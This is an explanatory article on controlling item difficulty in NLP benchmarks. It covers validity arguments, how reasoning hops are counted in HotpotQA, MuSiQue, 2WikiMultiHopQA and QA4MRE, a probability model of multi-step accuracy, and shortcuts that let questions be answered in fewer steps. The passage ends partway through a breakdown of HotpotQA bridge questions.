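# Controlling item difficulty in NLP benchmarks: reasoning-step counts, difficulty subsets and the measurement of skill

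## Item difficulty and why a benchmark needs to control it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read, write and answer questions in human language. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these systems. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule, and its headline result is nearly always an average, the share of questions that a system gets right. An item is one of those questions together with the material needed to answer and mark it, such as a passage to read and the correct answer. Most benchmarks are meant to measure how good a system is at a skill, which is a specified capability such as comparing numbers or linking facts from different documents.

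An average score doesn't show which items a system solved. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones. System A solves all the easy items and 10 of the hard ones, while System B solves 42 easy items and 28 hard ones. Both score 70%, although A is far more reliable on easy items and B solves far more of the hard ones. Readers can see this difference only if they know which items are hard.

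Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put the point in a formula. Let z₁ to zₙ be the difficulties of a benchmark's n items, on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and let s(z) be a system's expected performance on items of difficulty z. Then

score = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)].

The score therefore depends on the system's curve s and on where the builders placed their items. Two systems might both solve 95% of easy items, while one solves 60% of hard items and the other 20%. With nine easy items for every hard one, they score 91.5% and 87.5% and look nearly tied. With an even mix, they score 77.5% and 57.5%. If the builders place no items in some range of difficulty, a system can improve a great deal there and its score may barely change.

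Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together from a table of right and wrong answers. In 10 of the benchmarks, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread is only a neutral default, and a test designed for a particular use may have good reason to depart from it. But most users of a benchmark do not know how its items are distributed by difficulty.

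How much item difficulty matters depends on how close the systems are. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) re-ranked more than 3,000 language models by an ability estimate that accounts for the difficulty of each item. Models with identical accuracy received different estimates, and between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places. But ten places among 3,000 is a small move, and accuracy reconstructed from the new estimates closely matched the raw accuracy, so average accuracy gives a decent coarse ranking. It describes what a system can do much less well, because a system can get the same score on item sets of quite different make-up, as *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) illustrates with two hypothetical benchmarks.

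A test-taker's skill level, or proficiency, is how much of a skill it has, which shows in how hard an item it can solve. High-jump officials set the bar at known heights and record the highest one each athlete clears. Counting cleared bars without recording their heights would be a poor substitute, and averaging scores over items of unknown difficulty has the same problem.

### Difficulty and complexity

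Using "hard" and "complicated" interchangeably causes a good deal of confusion about benchmarks. *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, a survey by Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák for people who build educational software, separates complexity from difficulty by the data that each measure uses. Complexity measures use only the item, such as the length of its text, the number of concepts in its solution or the number of steps to the answer. Difficulty measures use only records of performance, such as the failure rate or the median response time. An item's complexity therefore doesn't depend on who answers it, while its difficulty is how likely test-takers of a given ability are to get it wrong.

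A short reading item might have the passage "The bakery closes at six and the bookshop closes at seven" and the question "When does the bookshop close?" A writer can make it harder in at least two ways without changing the question or the answer. One is to use a rarer word, as in "The bakery closes at six and the bibliopole closes at seven", so that the reader has to know that a bibliopole is a bookseller. Another is to require an inference, as in "The bakery closes at six and the bookshop an hour later", so that the reader has to work out the time. Failure rates might rise by the same amount in both cases, but the errors would mean different things. If the target skill is combining facts, only the second change makes the item harder in that skill. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, also distinguishes subjects that are hard because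 they demand deep inference from subjects that are hard because they require knowledge of rare facts, and recommends a separate index for each alongside the total score.

Benchmark builders usually lack performance data when they write their items, so they estimate difficulty with a proxy, an easily obtained feature such as the number of steps or the school grade of the intended reader. It is hard to tell in advance how well a proxy will work. In the data that Pelánek and colleagues collect on logic puzzles, solution length correlates at 0.77 with the median time people need for Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a jam, but at only 0.19 for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. Two versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with the same underlying structure can differ in difficulty by a factor of 16, purely because of how they present the problem. Similarly, a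 measure of sentence structure cannot show whether it is harder to name the capital of Angola or the capital of France, because the two questions have the same structure.

Expert judgement of difficulty is not always reliable. One experiment in the same survey compared algebra word problems with the equivalent bare equations. Students found the word problems easier, although most teachers had expected the opposite.

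### The checklist question

The demand that NLP benchmarks control difficulty has its clearest statement in a position paper by Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*. Their starting point is that no test defines language understanding. A test supplies evidence, and the people who rely on the result have to agree on how to read it. Researchers have a lot of freedom in that reading, and in the choice of items and metrics before it, which makes it easy to overclaim or underclaim. To limit this freedom Sugawara and Tsugita borrow the validity argument, a framework that the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed for psychological and educational tests. It breaks the path from a test to a decision into a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. They use a version with six, and illustrate it with SQuAD,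 a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles:

1. Domain definition: the tasks draw out the relevant knowledge and skills. SQuAD's builders labelled 100 questions by reasoning type, but reading also involves other types, such as reasoning about time and cause.
2. Evaluation: the scores and the items capture differences in performance that matter. SQuAD's metric counts overlapping words, which gives a one-dimensional picture.
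3. Generalization: the scores are reliable and others can reproduce them. Other researchers wrote similar questions for newspaper articles and product reviews, and systems did much worse on them.
4. Explanation: the scores reflect the construct, that is, the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
5. Extrapolation: the scores agree with results on related tasks.
6. Utilization: the results are useful, and the social effects of the test are acceptable.

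A checklist of 16 questions is organized by the links of this chain, and "Is there any control over the difficulty of items?" belongs to the fourth link, explanation. A separate question under the second link is whether the items are difficult and discriminative enough to tell systems apart. A benchmark can meet that requirement with any mixture of hard items, including items that are hard because of obscure vocabulary, provided that better systems solve more of them. The explanation question is stricter because the difficulty must come from the target skill. Otherwise, a high score is not evidence of a high level of that skill.

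Sugawara and Tsugita consider control over difficulty vital for measuring proficiency, and think that current research overlooks it. The problem, they say, is that degrees of a skill are hard to turn into examples of different difficulty. To see why, suppose the writer of the bookshop item wants a third level: "The bakery closes at six, the bookshop an hour after the bakery, and the café two hours before the bookshop. When does the café close?" This item has more steps, but the writer cannot tell from the text whether it is harder, by how much, or for whom. A test-taker who guesses that cafés close at five will even get it right without reading the passage.

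Sugawara and Tsugita see two partial substitutes for controlling item difficulty in existing datasets. One is the number of reasoning steps in multi-hop question answering, where each question links several facts, as in HotpotQA. They write that this number "may play this role". The other is the split of test items into easier and harder subsets, which they judge "exceedingly coarse for skill-wise analysis", meaning analysis that reports a separate result for each skill. These short remarks appear in an appendix without a supporting experiment or count of benchmarks, so they are best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

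### Difficult for whom?

Part of the problem is that difficulty depends on both the item and the test-taker. Pelánek and colleagues describe Czech students of English who find "stop" easy to recall and spell. In a recognition exercise, though, many confuse it with "stand" because the Czech translations sound alike. Speakers of another language would not have this confusion.

Item difficulty differs more between people and language models than between groups of students, though items that are hard for people also tend to be hard for models. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Model accuracy generally rises with the number of correct judgments. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles with no correct judgments and 46.8% of those with three. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43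 puzzles with no correct judgments, and a manual inspection of those puzzles found no single cause of their difficulty.

Items that are easy for people can also be hard for models. In the spelling puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people easily find words like "data" and "papa", but models miss them more than 92% of the time.

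Asking a model to label item difficulty does not reliably show how hard the items are for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of exam items' difficulty with the difficulty people experienced. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched, was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with people's experience.

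Sugawara and Tsugita argue that test creators who use IRT must use human responses if they want to tie scores to the target ability. That is reasonable when the ability is a human one such as reading comprehension. But the order of difficulty may differ between people and the systems under test, and then "solves items up to level three" no longer describes what a system can do.

### Easy by design

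Benchmark builders have also long selected items that people find easy. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) cites a standard definition of the reading task that covers only questions most native speakers can answer correctly. This is reasonable, because an answer that most people agree on is probably right, and the item is probably fair. However, as Sugawara and Tsugita point out, this requirement ensures quality but gives no control over difficulty. When nearly everyone answers nearly every item correctly, human failure rates are all close to zero and cannot be used to sort the items by difficulty.

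The policy also has a statistical drawback, described in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021). A few thousand items are typically enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which is the same relative reduction in error, takes about a hundred times as many.

Sugawara and colleagues sketched a set of graded questions about a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, then wanders into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" requires only one sentence of the passage, "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" requires linking sentences, and "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires a picture of the whole situation. The order is based on a psychological theory of reading, but they acknowledge that a reader might answer the second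 question just by looking for a place in the passage, without linking sentences.

### Collecting hard items

When benchmark items are too easy, builders can find harder ones by adversarial filtering, in which they run a reference system over candidate items and keep those it gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl object that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Suppose the reference system compares numbers perfectly but makes mistakes on rare names. The filter then removes the number comparisons and keeps the rare names, so the resulting test is very hard but doesn't measure number comparison, which a reading system still has to do. Filtering also favors systems that differ from the reference system without being better, because it has already removed the items that they get wrong and the reference system gets right.

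Sugawara and Tsugita turn this objection into a requirement that benchmark builders control how difficulty contributes to the target abilities. A filter shows only that a certain system failed an item at a certain time, whereas control would mean choosing the item's level of difficulty and the reason for it. Bowman and Dahl accept that filtering can still remove items that are easy because of trivial artifacts, and Sugawara and Tsugita cite work in which repeated rounds of adversarial collection improved the quality of the data, but improving the data does not grade it by difficulty.

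### Replies and later uses

The checklist soon gained support outside its original field. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review of how researchers test conversational systems that help users complete tasks, recommends it and considers its arguments applicable to other areas of NLP. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, reached a similar position from another tradition in educational testing. Their framework requires designers to describe, justify and support every choice, including how each item gives evidence of the capability it targets. Applying it to three well-known benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, they found poorly defined capabilities and design choices with little justification. This indirectly supports the diagnosis, because designers cannot grade items by degrees of a skill they have not defined.

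In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) also build on Kane. They argue that a measurement supports a claim only together with extra assumptions, and that researchers must narrow the claim when the evidence for those assumptions is weak. Applied to difficulty, this means that claiming a system has reached a certain level of skill requires assuming that the items at that level are hard because of the skill. Without evidence for that assumption, researchers can claim only that the system solves, say, 80% of these items.

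Defining levels of a skill requires a list of skills, and Bowman and Dahl question whether suitable taxonomies exist for most language tasks, or would be broad enough to turn into datasets. Experts who write items to order may also favour phenomena that researchers already study. Sugawara and Tsugita partly agree, saying that even experts find it difficult to label the detailed skills in an item unambiguously. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) nevertheless offers 18 scales, with written rubrics for rating how much of each an item demands.

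## Counting reasoning steps in multi-hop questions

Reasoning steps in a multi-hop question are hard to count because researchers define a step, or hop, differently. Some count the documents a reader needs, some count the single-fact questions that make up the full question, and some count the operations in a formal procedure for finding the answer.

### What counts as a hop

The simplest way to count reasoning steps is to count documents. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) defines multi-hop reasoning as reasoning with information from more than one document, and bases each of its 112,779 questions on a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs.

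Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, count single-fact questions instead. They represent a multi-hop question as a graph in which each node is a reasoning step and an arrow runs from each step to any later step that relies on its result. In their dataset, every node is a short question that a single paragraph answers.

The most formal count comes from *BREAK It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR), a notation that borrows from database query languages. A QDMR is a numbered list of short instructions in plain English, each of which performs one of 13 operations. A "select" step fetches a set of things, a "project" step looks up a property of those things, a "filter" step keeps the ones that meet a condition, and other steps count, compare, sort or do arithmetic. Later steps refer to earlier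 results by number. For example, finding how many states border Colorado takes three steps: fetch Colorado, fetch the border states of #1, and count #2. Wolfson and colleagues paid 64 crowd workers to write such lists for 83,978 questions from ten existing datasets, and named the collection Break.

These methods can give very different numbers for the same question. Take "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?", which comes from a third dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. A reader needs two documents, one Wikipedia article about each man. The reader also needs four single facts, because each article gives a date of birth and a date of death. In QDMR, the procedure could run as follows:

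1. Return Theodor Haecker.
2. Return Harry Vaughan Watkins.
3. Return the date of birth of #1.
4. Return the date of death of #1.
5. Return the date of birth of #2.
6. Return the date of death of #2.
7. Return the difference of #4 and #3.
8. Return the difference of #6 and #5.
9. Return which is the highest of #7, #8.

So the question has two, four or nine hops, depending on the counting method. Even the count of nine is not fixed, because a reader can tell that Watkins lived longer without subtracting any dates. Watkins was born in 1875 and Haecker in 1879, and Haecker died in April 1945, a month before Watkins. Steps 7 and 8 are therefore only one route to the answer.

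QDMR also has two levels of detail. Wolfson and colleagues noticed that a long phrase in a question often matches a long phrase in the text, and that a system which handles each fragment separately has more chances to make a mistake. They therefore defined a "high-level" version that merges certain neighbouring operations, such as fetching a named person and looking up that person's birthday. This reduces the question about Haecker and Watkins from nine steps to seven, although the question is no easier. In Break, about 72% of the detailed decompositions have three to six steps, while 60% of the high-level ones have only one or two. Part of that gap arises because the high-level version covers only questions about text, while the detailed one also covers databases and images.

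Annotators can also disagree within one version. Wolfson and colleagues give two equivalent decompositions of a request for flights from Atlanta to Baltimore on any airline on Thursday. One has five steps because it treats the origin, destination, day and airline as separate conditions. The other has three because it puts both cities into the opening step. Experts who reviewed 500 of the decompositions in Break judged 93.8% correct and fully broken down, and another 3.6% correct but not fully broken down. In one of the latter, a worker had found "the biggest sphere" in a single step, where the notation requires one step to get the sizes and another to pick the largest. These are good results for crowdsourced annotation, and they suggest that people can apply the notation consistently once its rules are settled.

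A deeper difference is that a QDMR step count depends on the wording of the question, whereas a document count depends on how an encyclopedia distributes its facts. Break's annotators saw only the question, never the text that answers it, and could use only words from the question, their inflections and a short list of function words. In QDMR, "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" takes two operations, fetching Lincoln and looking up his maternal grandfather. The annotators could not have written a step about his mother because the word "mother" does not appear in the question. If the question had said "the father of Abraham Lincoln's mother", there would be three operations. With either wording, a reader working from Wikipedia needs two articles if Lincoln's article names only his mother and hers names her father, but only one if some article mentions the grandfather directly.

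### HotpotQA: questions on linked articles

To fix the number of hops in advance, benchmark builders have to control which facts a question needs. Yang and colleagues first showed crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets it was hard to write a meaningful question that linked them. They then used Wikipedia's links to find related paragraphs. They extracted the hyperlinks from the opening paragraph of every English article and built a directed graph, with an arrow from article A to article B if A's opening paragraph links to B.

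A link of this kind usually supplies a bridge entity, a person or thing that connects the two paragraphs. Yang and colleagues give the example "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then find his date of birth. Some linked articles make poor bridges. Many articles link to countries without having much in common with them, and crowd workers struggle to ask anything interesting about a technical subject such as the internet protocol IPv4. Yang and colleagues therefore selected 591 categories of popular pages by hand, after checking samples from each to see whether someone could write a multi-hop question, and drew their bridge entities only from those categories.

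For each question, HotpotQA picked a bridge entity at random, picked an article that links to it, and asked a worker to write a question that needs the opening paragraphs of both articles. The worker also marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences needed to reach the answer. One question asks for the former band of a member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The worker marked three supporting facts in the paragraph about Mother Love Bone and two in a paragraph about an album by the former band, Malfunkshun. This question has two hops if we count documents and five if we count sentences.

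The procedure produced bridge questions about three quarters of the time. For the remaining quarter, workers received two paragraphs about things of the same kind, drawn from 42 hand-picked lists such as the world's highest mountains, and wrote a comparison question. Depending on its wording, a comparison question may require only one of the two articles. A reader asked whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, for example, can answer from the Iron Maiden article alone. Yang and colleagues therefore had workers write some yes/no questions, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?", which requires both articles.

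Two-hop questions can also require quite different kinds of reasoning. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand. In 42 of them, the reader has to identify a bridge entity before looking up the answer. Another 27 were comparisons, and 15 asked for something that satisfies two conditions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". In six more, the reader infers a property of one thing from another, as when a military unit is in a certain city because its base is there. Two needed more than two supporting facts, six needed just one paragraph, and two had no answer.

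HotpotQA offers almost no variation in step count because its question-collection procedure starts from pairs of paragraphs. A researcher who wants a scale from two steps to four needs another dataset. HotpotQA's easy, medium and hard labels come from a different procedure, which had little to do with counting steps beyond separating out questions that needed only one paragraph.

### MuSiQue: composing questions from smaller ones

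Trivedi and colleagues took a large set of single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined them into multi-hop questions, instead of asking people to write multi-hop questions directly. The number of hops in a question is the number of single-hop questions joined to make it.

They first filtered the single-hop questions, because even a small error rate compounds when several questions are combined into one. They dropped questions that none of five trained models could answer at all, since these were probably annotation errors, and questions whose paragraphs were very short or very long. They then paired questions where the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second, the answer to the second does not appear in the first, and the two come with different paragraphs. Three automatic checks made sure that the name referred to the same thing in both places. To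 filter out shortcuts, they discarded pairs in which a model could answer either question without the information it was supposed to need. They linked the remaining pairs into larger graphs.

Crowd workers then turned each graph into one natural-sounding question. A worker first checked whether the linked names referred to the same thing, which they did in 92% of cases, and then wrote a question using every part of the graph. Trivedi and colleagues paid 25 cents for a two-hop question, 40 for a three-hop and 60 for a four-hop.

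One of the three-hop questions is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Its parts are:

1. Where did Billy Giles die? (Belfast)
2. Which part of the UK is Belfast in? (Northern Ireland)
3. What is the currency of Northern Ireland? (the pound sterling)

The detailed QDMR version of this question would also have three steps, but different ones: fetch Billy Giles, look up where he died, and look up the currency used there. Northern Ireland would not appear because the question does not mention it, and most people who know that Belfast is in the UK would not need it. Northern Ireland is a hop because the currency question in the stock of single-hop questions happened to be about it.

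The graphs come in six shapes, one with two hops, two with three and three with four. Billy Giles's question is a three-hop chain, in which each step needs the answer to the one before. In the other three-hop shape, two separate questions feed into a final one. For example, the reader must work out that the sociological term McDonaldization comes from McDonald's and that the town of Horndean is in England, then find when the first McDonald's in England opened. The first two steps can be done in either order, so the longest chain has only two hops. The four-hop shapes vary in the same way, with longest chains of four, three and three. If keeping track of intermediate answers is what makes a question hard, the length of the longest chain might matter more than the total number of hops, and someone could check this using MuSiQue's printed graphs.

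The version of the dataset with only answerable questions contains 24,814 items. Its development set has 1,252 two-hop questions (52%), 760 three-hop questions (31%) and 405 four-hop questions (17%), and the test set has nearly the same mix. Two-hop questions therefore carry just over half the weight in an average over either set.

Trivedi and colleagues also kept the amount of text constant. Every item comes with 20 paragraphs: the ones needed to answer the question, plus distractors on similar subjects that do not help. A two-hop question needs two paragraphs and a four-hop question needs four, so the number of distractors falls from 18 to 16 as the hop count rises. This should make little difference, but it shows how hard it is to change only the number of steps.

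### 2WikiMultiHopQA: templates and rules

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions without human question writers. They combined Wikipedia with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a property and an object. Two triples that share an entity make a two-hop question. For instance, Summit Entertainment distributed the film *La La Land*, and Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment. A template with blanks for the names turns these facts into "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"

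Some pairs of relations combine into a single named relation, and for these Ho and colleagues used logical rules. For example, if B is A's mother and C is B's father, then C is A's maternal grandfather. The researchers extracted candidate rules automatically, checked them by hand, and kept 28. A question that uses a rule sounds simpler than one that spells out both relations, but the reader still has to find both facts and also know how they combine. Ho and colleagues call these inference questions and the *La La Land* type compositional questions, and both types have two hops.

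There are also comparison questions, like the one about Haecker and Watkins, and bridge-comparison questions, which need a bridging step for each of the two things compared. "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" requires the reader to identify two directors and then find their dates of birth, so it draws on four paragraphs. This type makes up about a fifth of the dataset and gives it some variation in the number of reasoning steps. As in HotpotQA, each item has ten paragraphs, of which six are distractors in bridge-comparison items and eight are distractors in the others.

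A question generated from several database triples may take a reader fewer steps than intended, because the reader sees articles and not triples. Ho and colleagues therefore also checked the text. For a bridge question, the first article had to mention the bridge entity but not the answer, and the second had to mention the answer. This excluded some valid inference rules. A person's place of birth and the country it lies in suggest a nationality, but most articles about people state the nationality outright, so a question on this pattern would usually take one step. Other rules gave questions with several correct answers. Someone with three children may have many grandchildren, for example, so Ho and colleagues kept only cases in which Wikidata lists a single value. These restrictions are one reason the dataset has 86,979 compositional questions and only 7,478 inference questions.

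The articles also sometimes don't support the facts in the database. Wikidata records Hrant Dink as the husband of the human rights activist Rakel Dink, but the sentence the automatic check picked from her article only describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues wrote rules to catch such cases, but still found a mismatch in eight of 100 questions sampled from the training set. A system would probably get many of these questions wrong, and a researcher who looked only at the step count would attribute the failures to reasoning.

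### QA4MRE: matched pairs

Sets of two-hop and three-hop questions usually differ in more than the number of hops. They concern different people and places, use different vocabulary, and draw on paragraphs that may differ in reading difficulty. A cleaner way to study the effect of a step is to write the same question twice, once with the step and once without.

In 2013 the organizers of QA4MRE, a series of reading tests for computer systems, introduced auxiliary questions to evaluate the level of inference that systems could manage (Sutcliffe, Peñas and colleagues, 2013, *Overview of QA4MRE main task at CLEF 2013*). Santos, Saias and Quaresma, who entered a system in the competition, describe these questions in *An Approach to the Main Task of QA4MRE-2013* as duplicates of main questions without the inference that the main question required. There were 240 main questions and 44 auxiliary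 ones.

For example, suppose a document says in one paragraph that Marta Ruiz founded a company called Orvane, and in another that Orvane makes a drug from willow bark. The main question might be "Which plant does Marta Ruiz's company use for its drug?" and the auxiliary version "Which plant does Orvane use for its drug?" Both questions have the same document, answer and multiple-choice options, and most of the same wording. If a system gets only the auxiliary version right, the most likely reason is that it did not connect Ruiz with Orvane. With unrelated questions, one would have to rule out many other explanations, or use enough questions for the other differences to average out.

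The test format also shows a weakness in counting documents. According to UNED's *QA4MRE* task page, each reading test consists of a single document with at least 15 questions. Systems could also consult a collection of background texts, but the principal answer had to be in the test document. If hops are counted by documents, a main question and its auxiliary version would usually both have one hop, although one requires an inference that the other does not.

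Matched pairs are not perfect either, because removing a step often changes how closely the question resembles the text. In the example, the auxiliary question contains the name "Orvane", which also appears in the sentence with the answer. A system that only matches words would find that sentence more easily, even if it cannot reason.

The results of Santos and colleagues may show this effect. Their system only counted how many keywords from the question and each option appeared in a text, with synonyms and broader terms added. In its best run it got 51 of the 240 main questions right (21%), about what blind guessing among five options would give. Subtracting the main questions from the combined totals leaves 13 correct out of 44 auxiliary questions (30%). All 44 came from three of the four topics, and the system also scored 21% on the main questions for those topics. The gap is about four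 questions, so it could be chance. If it is real, it cannot come from saving the system a step of reasoning, because the system did not reason in steps. A matched design needs results for each pair, but Santos and colleagues give only totals for each topic.

MuSiQue's construction could also yield such pairs. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question that identifies Sam Nujoma with one that asks who succeeded him, so the second question is already a simplified version of the whole. But Trivedi and colleagues removed every shorter multi-hop question that formed part of a longer one, to make the dataset more diverse. As a result, a three-hop question in MuSiQue has no two-hop counterpart, and comparing results across hop counts means comparing unrelated questions.

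### Why more steps should be harder

The usual case for treating step count as difficulty is a short piece of probability, which Trivedi and colleagues set out to explain their design. Suppose a system carries out any single step correctly with probability p, and that success on one step has no bearing on success on another. To answer a question with k steps, the system has to work out what the steps are and then get all of them right. It succeeds with probability at most

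p × p × … × p = p^k.

The "at most" allows for mistakes in working out the steps. For a system that gets nine steps in ten right, the limit is 0.9² = 0.81 for two steps, 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for three and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for four. The argument is attractive because it turns step count into a difficulty scale with predictable spacing. It also shows that the spacing depends on who takes the test:

| Success on one step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
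|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The accuracy gap between two-step and four-step questions is p² − p⁴. It is widest, at 25 percentage points, when p is about 0.71, and shrinks to two points when p is 0.99. A test with a few hundred questions of each kind would probably not detect a difference that small. The average score also depends on the mix of questions. If the formula held exactly, a system with p = 0.9 would average 76% on the MuSiQue development set, but 73% on a set with equal numbers of two-, three- and four-step questions.

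The argument needs three assumptions, and each can fail.

If some steps are harder than others, the probability of a correct answer is the product of different numbers, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, and a short question can be harder than a long one. Two steps with a success rate of 0.7 each give 0.49, while four steps at 0.9 give 0.66. Steps do vary in kind. *A hierarchical taxonomy for classifying hardness of inference tasks* (Gleize and Grau, 2014) grades questions by the type of inference required instead of the number of steps, and tests this grading on the 2013 QA4MRE questions. The hierarchy has seven classes, from matching words at the bottom to problems that need a model of the situation near the top. In one of the easier examples, the reader has to know that someone who bought a hamburger has obtained a sandwich. In one of the hardest, the reader has to work out how many people will have Alzheimer's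 disease by 2050, when according to the text one person in 85 will have it. This takes an estimate of the future world population, which the text doesn't give, and a division. Counting steps would put these two examples fairly close together. Gleize and Grau expect error rates to rise with the class, but they also say that the hierarchy is not meant to be absolute.

The formula p^k assumes that a system's mistakes on different steps are independent. But a system that knows a lot about Northern Ireland will probably get every step of the Billy Giles question right, and one that knows little may miss several. If mistakes always fall together, so that a system knows a subject either completely or not at all, then a system with p = 0.9 answers 90% of questions whatever their length. If two of its mistakes never fall on the same question, it answers 1 − k(1 − p), which is 60% for four steps. A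 system with p = 0.9 could therefore answer anywhere from 60% to 90% of four-step questions. The formula's 66% is within that range, but p^k is no longer an upper limit.

The formula counts only answers that the system reaches by doing every step. Trivedi and colleagues use r for the probability of answering a step without the results it depends on. A system could skip to the final step and succeed with a probability as high as r, which does not fall as the question gets longer. Suppose p is 0.9 and r is 0.7. Doing every step succeeds with probability 0.81 on two-step questions and 0.73 on three-step questions, both better than skipping to the final step. On four-step questions the probability falls to 0.66, and skipping works better.

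A system can also get yes/no questions right by guessing. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, 31% of answers are yes or no. If a system completes each step with probability p, guesses whenever it misses a step, and guesses right half the time, its success rate on a k-step question is ½ + ½p^k. For p = 0.9, that gives 0.91, 0.86 and 0.83 for two, three and four steps. The gap between two-step and four-step questions is half what it would be without guessing, even though the steps are the same.

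Trivedi and colleagues conclude that builders should make r smaller than p^k, so that systems are rewarded for doing all the steps. This becomes harder as questions require more steps and systems get weaker. For p = 0.9, r must be below 0.81 on two-step questions and below 0.66 on four-step ones. For p = 0.5, the limits are 0.25 and 0.06.

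## Questions answered in fewer steps than intended

A question's hop count is the number of reasoning steps its writer intended. If a reader can reach the answer in fewer steps, the count overstates how much reasoning the question requires. Researchers call the shorter route a shortcut.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The intended steps are to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, and then find his best-known novel. But the accompanying paragraphs describe only one person as best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can pick out the novel without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. In a similar question that does need both steps, the paragraphs offer three possible novels, so the reader has to identify the author to choose among them.

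The Vonnegut question lacks connected reasoning, in which each step requires the answers to the steps before it. Whether a question has this property depends on the paragraphs as well as the wording. If the paragraphs also described another writer famous for a satirical novel, the same question would need both steps.

### What a shortcut does to a scale of steps

If a system can take a shortcut by answering the last step alone with probability r, and uses whichever route works better, its accuracy is the larger of p^k and r, so it never falls below r.

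For p = 0.9 and r = 0.75, accuracy is 0.81 on two-step questions and 0.75 on both three-step and four-step questions. Adding a fourth step therefore doesn't make the questions harder, and adding more steps wouldn't either.

The shortcut becomes the better route once k exceeds ln r / ln p. With r = 0.75, that happens at two steps for a system with p = 0.8, at three for p = 0.9 and at six for p = 0.95:

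| Success on one step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On four-step questions, the strongest and weakest of these systems are 6 points apart, but without the shortcut they would be 40 points apart, at 0.81 and 0.41. The shortcut therefore hides differences in skill most on the questions with the most steps. Real systems do not choose between routes this neatly, and r varies from question to question, so the table shows only the direction of the effect.

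### HotpotQA with one paragraph at a time

In 2019, two groups separately tested how many HotpotQA questions need two paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that could not combine paragraphs because it read each of a question's ten paragraphs separately, using BERT, a language model from the year before. For each paragraph, the system produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then chose the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score.

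This system reached an F1 of 67 on HotpotQA. F1 measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the correct one, here from 0 to 100. Published systems, many of them designed to combine paragraphs, scored between 58 and 70 on the dataset's hidden test set.

Min and colleagues then tried something similar with people. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions without one of the two paragraphs that each question was supposed to require. They scored 82, while another group who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87. To find out why the missing paragraph mattered so little, the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

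- 27 needed both steps. One asked for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, and the distractors mentioned several universities.
- 35 needed one step because the distractors were weak. One asked which government position a certain film actress had held, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held any.
- 26 contained a redundant clue. One described the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description was unnecessary.
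- 8 had only one part to begin with, such as a question about an album's release date.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

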